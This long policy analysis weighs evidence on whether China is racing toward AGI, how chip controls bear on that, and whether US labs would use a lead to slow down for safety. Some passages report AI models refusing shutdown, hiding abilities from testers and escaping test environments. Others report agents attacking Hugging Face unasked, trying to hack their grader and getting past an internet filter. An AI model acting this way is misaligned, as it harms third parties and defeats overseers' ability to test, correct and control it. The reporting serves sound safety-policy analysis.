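On the day of the Foreign Ministry's first reply, China's national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260) released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The cyberspace regulator guided the work, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The committee shares some of Amodei's concerns. In the preface, it writes that AI has begun to show self-accelerating, recursive improvement, and it calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of progress will escape human control. It also describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of test environments into real systems.

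Two other passages show how the committee's view differs from Amodei's. The committee calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务), although it also wants shared guidelines on catastrophic risks and AI to remain under human control at all times. It counts export controls among the safety risks because they can cut off supplies of chips, software and tools.

The concern about control predates Amodei's essay. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) had already found growing worry about loss of control in the previous version of the framework. In June 2026, Premier Li Qiang warned of the risk of "losing control" of technology (The Standard, *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*).

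Regulators have done more than issue warnings. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report, describes a May 2026 policy that requires developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by AI agents. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national safety standard for agents, which Brian Tse, head of the research group Concordia AI, says would be the first in the world.

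Warnings are weak evidence of restraint, because American companies also warn of catastrophe while they build more powerful models. Binding rules are stronger evidence, but only if they are burdensome to follow. If the mandatory standard forced a leading company to hold back a finished model for several months, that would be good evidence that Beijing puts some safety goals above speed. If every company could meet the standard with a few extra documents, it would be very weak evidence.

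Chinese companies' practices also give some reason for doubt. Dong Yinpeng, chief scientist of the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, says in Global Times' *Trustworthiness key battleground in next phase of AI devt* that safety researchers mostly look for flaws after a product exists, and that this is increasingly inadequate. A company that publishes a model's weights accepts a real risk, because it can't recall them if someone later finds a serious flaw. But it could accept that risk to win customers rather than to reach AGI first.

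### Racing, distrust or a preference for growth

China would probably have rejected Amodei's proposal whether or not it was racing. He asked in the same essay for a slowdown and for measures to keep China behind, and few governments would accept both. In an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington wants it from Beijing while restricting Beijing's computing power. Suppose China had a 95 per cent chance of rejecting the proposal if it was racing and an 85 per cent chance if it wasn't. The likelihood ratio would then be only 1.1, so the rejection would be weak evidence that China is racing.

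The Trump administration rejected the slowdown too, arguing in part that China wasn't slowing down. Kendra Schaefer, head of technology policy research at Trivium, argues on the Trivium China Podcast that China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. Her view fits the DeepSeek engineer's remark and Guo's two statements fairly well.

Distrust doesn't explain everything, though. Gao says that development is paramount, and the framework states the same priority. A government that wants AI mainly for economic growth may refuse to slow down even if it trusts the other side and doesn't care who reaches AGI first. American developers who paused would then have a rival that kept moving, just as they would if China were racing. But a government that wants growth should be easier to bargain with than one that is racing. It could accept limits on a few dangerous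 kinds of research, such as work on the self-rewriting systems Gao mentions, if it could keep the industrial uses.

China's response to a proposal that didn't lock in the American lead would help to tell these motives apart. Washington could offer equal limits on both sides with no new chip restrictions. If China is distrustful, it might accept once it could check American compliance. If it wants growth, it might accept narrow limits but refuse broad ones. If it is racing toward AGI, it would look for reasons to refuse both, or agree and cheat.

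The evidence from 2026 slightly lowers the probability that the Chinese leadership is racing. A reader who began the year at 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4, would multiply those odds by 1.3 for the Five-Year Plan, 1.1 for the rejection and one half for the H200 limits. That gives odds of about 0.18 to 1, or a probability of 15 per cent. The framework and the 16 models hardly change this. It is much more likely that at least one large Chinese company is trying to reach AGI as fast as its resources allow, and DeepSeek is the obvious candidate.

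### Why the answer cuts both ways

If China is not racing toward AGI, the controls may be unnecessary, or they may start the race they are meant to help the United States win. Chan says two rounds of American restrictions, the first against Huawei and ASML's sales and the second beginning in October 2022, shocked Beijing into making self-sufficiency in chipmaking a priority. A similar shock over AGI could start the fear-driven race that The Cairo Review describes. Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy whom Qian quotes, fears that a country that comes to believe in AGI late will pay more and take more dangerous risks to catch up.

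If China is already racing toward AGI, export controls can't start a race, and they may be the only thing that slows China down, since a racing government won't agree to a pause just because its rival asks. The critics' strongest objection, that controls provoke a race, is then much weaker, although the controls could still make the race more hostile.

The probability that China is racing can decide whether the controls help on balance. Suppose the controls lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by 4 percentage points if China is racing and raise it by 1 point if it isn't. They then help on balance if the chance that China is racing is above 1/(4 + 1), or 20 per cent. A reader who puts that chance at 15 per cent would narrowly oppose them on this question alone. If the controls raise the risk by only half a point when China isn't racing, the threshold falls to 11 per cent and the same reader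 would support them.

There are two reasons to think this harm is small. First, a country can be close behind without racing. An American developer that paused for a year would lose its lead of about seven months even if the Chinese government had no interest in AGI.

Second, the controls may be one reason China isn't racing. Chan and Qian both attribute China's interest in efficiency and robots partly to its shortage of chips. Anyone who argues for lifting the controls because China isn't racing assumes that it would behave the same way with plenty of chips. That assumption is doubtful for the companies, given how many H200s ByteDance and Alibaba tried to buy. It is safer for the leadership, which chose to limit imports of those chips.

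### Grading possible observations

The estimates in the table are rough judgements about China's leadership for the period to the end of 2027. They focus on the leadership because only it can turn the ambitions of a few companies into a national race.

| Observation | Chance if racing | Chance if not racing | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing pools the leading companies' best chips in one laboratory | 30% | 10% | 3 |
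| Beijing orders leading developers to keep new models and methods secret | 40% | 10% | 4 |
| Both of these | 20% | 2% | 10 |
| Beijing exempts a leading developer from the agent safety standard | 20% | 5% | 4 |
| A national plan calls for China to "achieve" AGI instead of "explore" it | 50% | 35% | 1.4 |
| Beijing rejects another American call to slow down | 95% | 85% | 1.1 |
| A safety rule delays a leading Chinese model by months | 10% | 30% | 1/3 |

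Orders to pool chips or keep secrets would be good evidence that China is racing, because it would have to give up something valuable to carry them out. Pooling takes chips from companies that are using them to earn money, and secrecy would end the open-weight publishing that has made Chinese models popular around the world. Either order could still have another cause. Scarcity alone might lead to pooling. Schaefer thinks a major security incident could change Beijing's policy on open-weight models, and that Beijing might then become more secretive instead of sharing what had happened. Secrecy after such an incident should count for much less, perhaps a factor of 1.5.

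Changes in wording are weak evidence of whether China is racing toward AGI, because ministries and companies have many reasons to adopt fashionable terms. A date and a budget would be stronger evidence. If a plan promised AGI by 2030 and set aside chips for it, the chip allocation should count for more than the promise.

A reader who starts at 15 per cent and sees both pooling and secrecy should move to about 64 per cent. If 2027 ends with neither, the estimate should fall to about 10 per cent, but only if outsiders would have noticed them. A government that wanted to race in secret would hide the pooling as well as the models, so the estimate should fall less unless analysts know where China's best chips are. It would be an early sign of a hidden programme if companies suddenly stopped publishing or couldn't get chips they had paid for.

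## Judging whether chip scarcity pushes China toward one national AI project

China's government might order the country's best chips pooled in one laboratory because it is racing toward AGI, or because it has too few chips to supply several laboratories. Critics of the controls worry about the second possibility, because the controls would then have helped create the centralised rival they were meant to hold back.

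### From a shortage to a single project

The argument has four steps.

1. Chips spread over many companies can't support the largest training runs.
2. The state therefore starts to decide who gets chips.
3. Officials who hand out chips begin to decide what the recipients do with them.
4. They end up putting the chips, the researchers and the money into one project.

Chinese training runs are smaller than American ones. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a staff paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, compares the largest runs of 2025. xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max took 1.5 × 10^25, about a thirty-third as many. China's own chips are also thinly spread. According to Mint's *Huawei’s Plan to Become China’s Nvidia*, Huawei has shipped more than 1,000 of its AI computing systems, each containing hundreds of chips, to more than 370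 customers, or about three systems per customer.

But the estimate of about 4,500 Blackwell chips for Kimi K3 suggests that a good model doesn't need a large share of China's chip stock. This weakens the first step of the argument, at least until the November rule takes away the rented clusters.

The state already allocates some chips. TrendForce's *SMIC Reportedly Rations Output as China Faces Widening AI Chip Crunch* cites a November 2025 Wall Street Journal report that the authorities were steering SMIC's limited output toward Huawei. They had also reportedly ordered state-backed data centres to use only domestic AI chips. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reports that in July 2026 officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could buy some H200s if they explained how many they needed and why. The total might be less than 200,000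 chips.

By asking companies why they want chips, officials gain a way to influence what those companies train, but there is no public sign that they have used it. CSET notes that Huawei helps develop AI models, but Huawei also sells its AI systems to hundreds of customers, so giving it SMIC's output doesn't concentrate the chips in one project. Benjamin Ho of Maybank says in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* that buyers like DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest domestic chips. If the government had chosen DeepSeek to lead a national project, it would be unlikely to make the company wait that long. For now, officials seem to be handing out chips without directing research.

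### What keeps the companies apart

China's largest technology companies are responding to the shortage by building separate chip supplies. Tencent may move up to half of its 2027 Nvidia budget, which was at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.4 billion), to domestic suppliers. The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* reports that some of this may go to Enflame, a chipmaker Tencent backs. Alibaba plans to spend more on its own chip unit, T-Head, and ByteDance plans to spend more on chips it designs itself. Three big companies from other parts of the technology industry have also started to develop their own language models, according to The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*.

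The different AI chips in China are hard to combine. A state research academy quoted in Global Times' *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (2026) calls poor compatibility between them a major obstacle to using the country's computing power flexibly. For each chip design, engineers have to adapt a model's basic operations, its use of memory and how it divides work among chips. If Beijing seized ten companies' chips now, it would own several clusters that work badly together.

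Local governments also have competing interests. Luong reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud companies' power bills by as much as half. Each province wants its own data centres, so a single national cluster would disappoint nearly all of them.

The leadership's preference for using AI widely is also a reason not to pool chips, because the chips for one very large training run would have to come from hospitals, factories and paying customers. Companies that mainly apply AI are barely affected by the shortage. Jia Zijian, who founded an education technology firm, says in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* that few of them train models, and that those that do don't need very powerful chips. So Beijing can pursue most of what it has said it wants from AI without a national project.

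Scarcity could still reduce the number of developers without any order from Beijing. Ho expects fierce competition for domestic computing power, in which Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba have the advantage because they invested early. Moonshot and MiniMax might have to rent from these rivals. Tencent is also backing DeepSeek's latest funding round, according to *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026). China could end up with three or four competing giants, which is still far from one national project.

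### Where China stands in late 2026

The table sets out four degrees of state control.

| Stage | What the state does | What companies still decide | China in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy | Pays part of the cost of chips, power or research | What to build, and with which chips | Well established |
| Guided allocation | Influences who gets which chips | Which models to train | Established for chips |
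| Forced mergers | Makes rivals combine their teams | Little beyond daily management | No known case in AI models |
| National project | Pools chips, researchers and funds for one goal | Almost nothing | No known case in AI models |

Most state support still takes the form of subsidies. CSIS puts government support for self-sufficiency in semiconductors at more than $100 billion, including a state chip fund set up in 2014. American officials cited by Buckley and Barnes in *China's spies set sights on AI chips years before Nvidia scandal* say China's main spy agency has set up a team to help Chinese firms buy or smuggle chips. This help is unusually active, but it goes to firms in general rather than to one national project.

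The national computing network could move China further along the scale. Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reports that officials are drafting a plan to spend two trillion yuan on data centres over five years. State companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of them, at least 80 per cent of the technology would be Chinese, and the centres would form one network by 2028. The state would then control many chips directly, without having to take them from anyone. However, the spending would be about $59 billion a year, or 8 per cent of what the largest American companies plan to spend in 2026. The plan was still at an early stage in June, it aims mainly at wider use of AI, and nobody has explained how private data centres would fit in.

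The state-funded AGI institutes in Beijing and Wuhan look more like the beginnings of a national project, since AGI is their stated aim. But CSET describes two separate blocs. One, led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, builds large models that are supposed to evolve in use. The other, formed by Peking University, Tsinghua University and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, wants AI to learn from a physical or simulated environment. Both blocs opened institutes in the same Wuhan development zone, where the second is building a simulator of a whole society, partly as a tool for governing cities.

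The institutes had modest computing power when CSET described them in 2025. The Wuhan centre that hosts the first bloc's main model had 400 petaflops, equal to about 400 H100s if officials counted 16-bit calculations. The model had a claimed 100 billion parameters, a tenth as many as Qwen3-Max. A government in a hurry to build AGI through these institutes would have given them far more computing power. Qian adds that state-backed laboratories stretch the language of the AI Plus programme to justify research on AGI, which suggests that much of the push for AGI comes from the scientists.

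Chip scarcity also can't explain why these institutes exist. The Beijing institute dates from September 2020 and the first bloc's Wuhan institute from December 2021, both before the October 2022 controls.

Limits on researchers' travel are also weak evidence that chip scarcity is pushing China toward one national project. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Fear of losing secrets or staff explains the advice better than chip scarcity does, since keeping researchers at home doesn't save any chips.

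China has therefore reached guided allocation for chips but is still mostly at the subsidy stage for models. The previous section put the chance of pooling in one laboratory by the end of 2027 at 30 per cent if China's leadership is racing and 10 per cent if it isn't. With a 15 per cent chance that it is racing, the overall chance is 13 per cent. About two-thirds of that comes from cases in which China isn't racing, where scarcity is the most plausible cause. But lower Chinese spending would leave China with fewer chips even without the controls, so the controls account for only part of this risk.

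### Ten companies and one training run

Suppose ten Chinese companies have equal stocks of identical chips, and each can do a training run the size of Qwen3-Max's. Together they could do one of 1.5 × 10^26 operations, still less than a third the size of Grok 4's, but they would have to give up nine separate programmes. Taking turns on one big cluster wouldn't avoid this. Each company would finish its run in a tenth of the time, but none could do a run ten times larger unless the others gave up theirs.

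The formula for converting compute into months roughly estimates a national project's gain over the strongest single company, if effective compute at the frontier grows 15-fold a year.

| Share of the pool the largest company already had | Share of the pool that works together | Increase in its compute | Months gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | All | 10-fold | 10.2 |
| 10 per cent | Half | 5-fold | 7.1 |
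| 30 per cent | All | 3.3-fold | 5.3 |
| 30 per cent | Half | 1.7-fold | 2.3 |

The bottom rows are more realistic, because China's chip stocks are very unequal and its chips don't combine well. A gain of two to five months is about what the controls have probably added to the American lead. If the controls caused the pooling, they could undo most of their own effect.

The formula leaves out what the nine abandoned programmes would have discovered. If each of ten companies had a 10 per cent chance a year of finding a method as useful as DeepSeek's best ones, the chance that at least one would succeed in a given year would be 65 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single laboratory pursuing one approach. A large laboratory could reduce this loss by pursuing several approaches, but it would probably try fewer than ten rival companies would, because its managers would be more likely to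 agree with one another.

### The lithography precedent

China has already responded to one American-led restriction with something close to a national project. Washington began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to keep ASML's EUV machines out of China, and Beijing's effort to build its own began about a year later. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reports that Ding Xuexiang, a confidant of Xi Jinping, runs the wider semiconductor strategy, and that Huawei coordinates a network of companies and state institutes with thousands of engineers. It also reports that recruits at a laboratory in Shenzhen received identity cards in false names, and that Huawei isolates its teams so they don't know what the others are working on.

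A second case involves older deep ultraviolet machines. Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* cites a source who says that a state-owned company called Aishengna has taken in teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up with links to Huawei. It isn't known whether Beijing ordered this. The move is the closest thing to a merger under state ownership, and it shows that China has more than one project even in lithography.

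There are several reasons to doubt that Beijing would organise AI models in the same way.

- ASML's machine already exists, so Chinese engineers can take old ones apart and copy them. The best AI model changes every few months, and nobody knows which method will produce the next one.
- China had no company that could sell an advanced lithography machine, so the state had little to disrupt. It has many companies that sell AI models, and they are only about seven months behind.
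- An EUV machine needs mirrors, lasers and light sources from many specialists, and someone has to coordinate them. A single company can train a model if it has enough chips.

The precedent would fit better if American developers showed clearly how to build AGI. China would then have less need to try ten different approaches and more need to do one very large training run. The precedent is therefore a poor guide to 2027 but could be a better one later, especially if AGI turns out to depend mostly on compute.

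### Would one project be more dangerous?

Secrecy is the most obvious danger. The Shenzhen team completed its prototype in early 2025, and the public learned of it only in December. An AI project run the same way would stop publishing weights and methods, so foreign researchers could no longer test China's best models for dangerous abilities. The army would probably have more say in it than in a company that sells chatbots. Officials who had staked their careers on the project might also ignore warnings, and there would be no domestic rival to point out its mistakes.

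On the other hand, a single laboratory would not have the reasons to cut corners that ten competing developers have. It could concentrate its safety researchers and protect one set of weights instead of ten. The end of open-weight releases would also keep dangerous models away from criminals. Foreign governments would have one organisation to bargain with and, if Beijing allowed it, to inspect.

How much a national project would ease bargaining depends on how well Beijing can control its companies now. A weak government might be able to make a credible promise only by combining ten developers into one. But Beijing already limits which chips its companies may buy and is drafting a mandatory safety standard for AI agents. It could probably make them keep an agreement without merging them, so the gain for bargaining would be small and the loss of openness large. On balance, a national project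 would probably increase the danger, though this judgement would change if the project came about as part of an agreement to slow down.

### Proposals for an American project

Americans have proposed a national AGI project too, although their companies have most of the world's best chips. In its 2024 report to Congress, the commission that published Luong's paper recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. That year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that the government would take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028. He based this on AGI's military importance and the need to keep its secrets from China.

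Scarcity can't explain these proposals. Fear of a rival and worry about theft would be enough to prompt similar ones in Beijing, even if Chinese companies could buy all the chips they wanted. So a Chinese national project would not by itself prove that the controls had backfired. But such fears don't easily lead to a national project, since the United States has so far left AGI to its companies. A shortage could be the deciding factor in China by making companies less able to compete alone.

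### Telling scarcity from other causes

If Beijing does pool its leading companies' chips, the details will help show whether the main cause was scarcity, fear of the United States, or a wish for tighter political control. The estimates below compare scarcity with the other two explanations.

| Observation after pooling begins | Chance if scarcity is the main cause | Chance if it is not | Likelihood ratio |
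|---|---|---|---|
| Companies give up chips but keep their researchers | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Start-ups without chips join first, and ByteDance stays out | 50% | 20% | 2.5 |
| Pooling ends once domestic chips are plentiful | 40% | 10% | 4 |
| Beijing also merges companies in fields that need few chips | 10% | 30% | 1/3 |
| New travel bans and secrecy orders come with it | 20% | 60% | 1/3 |

Evidence on the argument's first step will arrive sooner. Triolo, quoted by Lin, calls 2027 a critical year for whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs. If DeepSeek trains a strong V5 mainly on Huawei chips, that will show that one company can manage without pooling, and the chance of a national project by the end of 2027 should fall from 13 per cent to perhaps 10. If several companies fail to finish large runs after the February licensing deadline, the chance should rise to about 20 per cent.

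Timing would also help show whether scarcity or fear led to pooling. Scarcity would be the more likely cause if pooling came within a few months of those failures, and fear if it came after the launch of an American national project. If the shortage had also worsened around the time of that launch, outsiders probably couldn't tell which was the cause.

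## Judging whether the United States would spend its lead on safety

A lead over China makes AI safer only if American developers use some of it to slow down and work on safety. The developers have to be willing to do this, and the government has to require it or at least permit it. Several developers slowed down during 2026, so there is now some evidence about their willingness. There is less evidence about the government, and very little about how the developers used the time.

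### The race between American companies

The main objection is that American companies race each other as well as China. According to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), from the partisan site Freedom Bunker, Amodei wrote in his second essay on slowing down that the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months.

Suppose a company is two months ahead of its nearest American rival and seven months ahead of China. A six-week delay uses up 70 per cent of its lead over the rival but only 20 per cent of its lead over China. If chip controls add three months to the lead over China, the same delay uses up 14 per cent of that lead, but still 70 per cent of the lead over the rival. So the controls give the company almost no extra time to slow down if its American rivals don't slow down too.

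The objection is much weaker if all the leading American companies slow down by the same amount, because their relative positions stay the same and only the lead over China limits how much they can slow down. The controls can therefore enable a slowdown mainly when a law or an agreement covers the whole American industry. If neither is likely, the possibility of a slowdown is a weak argument for the controls, however long the lead is.

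A longer lead could also make such a law easier to pass. 80,000 Hours reports that David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser, said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China", so every month counts. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, he argued that the country could not risk slowing AI development with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. An 18-month lead would weaken that argument, though people who dislike regulation for other reasons would still oppose the law.

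### Five slowdowns in 2026

In July, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while they were taking a hacking test. Nobody had asked them to attack it. They also tried to hack into the program that graded them. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused part of its training in August and moved resources to safety.

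OpenAI gives the length of that pause in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic describes its own pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Press Trust of India and Reuters reported OpenAI's two decisions in September.

| Month | Developer | What it slowed | Length | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest planned run | The attack on Hugging Face |
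| August | Anthropic | External hacking tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks | Its models had broken into three organisations during tests |
| September | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Until it had better safeguards | An agent in training got past an internet filter on 20 September |
| September | OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved | In internal tests the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do |
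| November | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks, to January | No incident, according to Amodei |

The Associated Press instead tied OpenAI's September pause to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer. Either way, the first four slowdowns all followed a break-in or a failed test. A company whose agents have just attacked third parties has to find out why, whether it is ten months ahead of China or level with it. These four cases show that American developers will stop for a few weeks after such an incident, but they are almost no evidence that the lead over China made the stops possible.

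Anthropic's November delay is more informative. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports Amodei as saying that the company was acting before any specific security incident, mainly to better protect the new model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at spotting misuse. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, so Anthropic was giving up time to a rival that was still releasing models.

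There are reasons not to make too much of the six-week delay. The summer's incidents had changed Amodei's mind about the pace of AI, so the delay isn't fully independent of them. Anthropic had also found more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. It had the leading public model at the time, by the index that Tom's Hardware cites, and a company ahead of its American rivals can delay for six weeks more easily than one that is behind them.

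The delay may also set progress back by less than six weeks, because researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime and a training run that starts in January can use the improvements. Investors didn't seem worried. Anthropic's newly listed shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading after the announcement, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

### Promises that depend on rivals

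In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its promise to stop training a model that crossed a danger threshold unless it could be sure the model was safe. Semafor reports that one executive said it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Under the new policy, Anthropic will delay a dangerous model only while it believes it has "a significant lead", a phrase that Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* takes from Axios.

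Under this policy, Anthropic slows down if it is ahead and keeps going if it isn't, which is very close to the fifth premise of the "help" argument. But Anthropic must be ahead of every serious competitor, so a long lead over China wouldn't satisfy the condition if OpenAI were level with Anthropic.

Anthropic's main reason for the change was a collective action problem, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The danger from AI depends on what all the leading developers do, so a careful company that falls behind can no longer do useful safety research and leaves less careful ones in the lead. Futurism quotes the policy's warning that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but every company can use it, and if they all do, none of them will slow down.

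Seven months later, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the industry had to slow down after all, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a more capable group of agents that behaved like the one at Hugging Face could cause catastrophic damage within six to 12 months. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits, and that governments then seek agreement with China. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators regardless of what its rivals did.

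Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that pacing was needed and promised to let in evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied in mid-September that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, according to ETV Bharat, though he also said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. One dissenter of Meta's size could make a voluntary agreement hard to keep, because a rich rival would catch up while the others slowed down.

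On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model in research on future models, with an exemption for safety work. The wait may increase over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). He wants a law that sets the wait at 60 to 90 days.

A rough calculation shows how much these waits would slow a company down. If each new model makes research 10 per cent faster than the last one did, and a company finishes six such models a year, a 14-day wait loses 1.4 days of progress per model, or about eight days a year. A 90-day wait loses 54 days a year. Anthropic has adopted the shorter wait by itself and asked Congress to impose the longer one on everyone, as one would expect from a company that wants a slowdown but fears its rivals.

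OpenAI replied within hours with its own essay. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and that each step up require proof of sufficient safeguards. They wrote that OpenAI's September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that the company often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow similar standards, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. The Spanish-language Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that they didn't explain who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the limits. Amodei wants government agencies or licensed testers to be able to block a model.

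Employees are pushing in the same direction. More than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a letter asking the American government to help build a way to slow frontier AI if necessary (Fortune, 2026). Amodei (2026) explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that staff opinion matters because a company becomes much more interested in a safety practice once a few recruits say they turned the company down over it. This pressure may well work for practices that require little sacrifice, but it's less clear that it would persuade a company to let a rival overtake it.

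### Whether Washington would require a slowdown or allow one

Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". At the end of that month, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. On 29 September, he and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for each company. The Associated Press described the accord as self-policing, and no court can enforce it. It could make a later slowdown easier to verify, but it doesn't oblige anyone to slow down.

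Congress is more open to the idea. Democrats take the majority in January 2027, which improves the chances of a law, but Trump could veto it, and an override takes two-thirds of both houses. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further than Amodei and permanently ban superintelligent AI. Their bill has little chance while Trump is president, but it could make a 90-day waiting period look moderate.

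The administration is less opposed to intervention than its speeches suggest, and has been willing to hold models back for national security. According to Hindustan Times, the administration banned non-Americans from using Anthropic's Fable 5 in June, and Anthropic switched the model off for everyone. The White House had also responded to Claude Mythos's hacking ability by setting up what ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* calls a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" for frontier models. These measures restrict who can use a finished model, but a company can still build the next one just as fast.

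The companies might also need the government's permission to slow down together, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit production. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would require government support. An administration that doesn't want to order a slowdown could still let companies agree on one, which would be politically much easier than signing a law. The Trump administration hasn't offered to do so.

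Some safety rules require neither a lead nor a slowdown. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* lists several that cost little, such as publishing a safety policy, protecting whistleblowers and testing whether a model can help someone build biological weapons. Congress could pass all of these even if China were only one month behind. Passing them would be good news, but it would be almost no evidence of whether the United States would use a longer lead for safety.

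### What the companies do with the time

Amodei thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, because models then couldn't act coherently in the world and could hardly deceive anyone, so studying them would have taught researchers little about controlling later ones. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine. If he is right, a month of slowdown would do more for safety now than it would have three years ago, and a country with a limited lead should save most of it for the period just before AI becomes dangerous.

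Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei would use the time gained by slowing down for more careful operations, alignment, better tests, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*. OpenAI says it used its September pause for safety and security work. Neither company has published how many people or chips it moved to such work, or for how long. A developer that stops a training run can also use the idle chips to serve customers, which brings in revenue without improving safety.

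Some of the work also protects the lead instead of spending it. One of the two main purposes of Anthropic's November delay is to secure the next model's weights, which makes theft less likely but doesn't make the model better behaved.

Outside evaluators could show how companies use the time. Six researchers from METR have worked inside Anthropic since mid-October. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes this but writes that the companies have given less than the employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their trade secrets. He also doubts that written risk assessments would restrain a company that wanted to get around them. If METR reported how many people and chips a company moved to safety during a pause, outsiders would not have to rely on the company's own account.

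### What a slowdown would cost

In December, ChinaTalk examined two kinds of slowdown. Under input limits, American developers would use less compute, or less AI in their own research. Under release delays, they would keep building at full speed but test each new model for longer before releasing it. ChinaTalk concludes that input limits would use up much of the American lead but not all of it, and that release delays would probably leave the real gap unchanged and might widen it.

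Input limits would use up little of the lead, the argument goes, because each step up in ability takes a multiple of the compute used for the last one. American developers would lose 1.3 months of lead if they gave up a quarter of their compute, 3.1 months if they gave up half, and 6.1 months if they gave up three-quarters, according to the formula that converts compute into months, with 15-fold yearly growth. They could give those chips to safety researchers, so giving up a few months of lead would allow a huge increase in safety work.

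These figures are for a single cut, after which compute grows as before. Freezing compute at today's level would reduce the lead far more. Only the threefold yearly gain from algorithms would remain, so American progress would fall to about 40 per cent of its usual speed. The lead would then shrink by about seven months every year if China kept its usual pace.

What the United States would lose by slowing down depends mainly on whether China would keep its usual pace. A post of 1 December 2026 on the forum LessWrong splits Chinese AI capability into a homegrown part, which Chinese developers would have without American help, and a part derived from American models and methods. If the Americans slow down, the homegrown part keeps growing, but the derived part grows more slowly because there is less new American work to learn from. *America First*, by mtslive, had similarly argued that a follower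 that depends on the leader's models won't necessarily take the lead when the leader slows down.

ChinaTalk puts China's lag behind the United States at about seven months with copying and about 14 without it, which implies that copying closes about half the gap. The table assumes that copying would continue to close half the gap and that China's own progress would keep its usual pace. "Time gained" means how much later American developers reach a given level of ability, so a year of American development at half speed gains six months.

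| Time gained for safety | Gap if all Chinese progress keeps its usual pace | Gap if copying closes half the distance | Gap if China can no longer copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 months | 7 months | 14 months |
| 3 months | 4 months | 5.5 months | 11 months |
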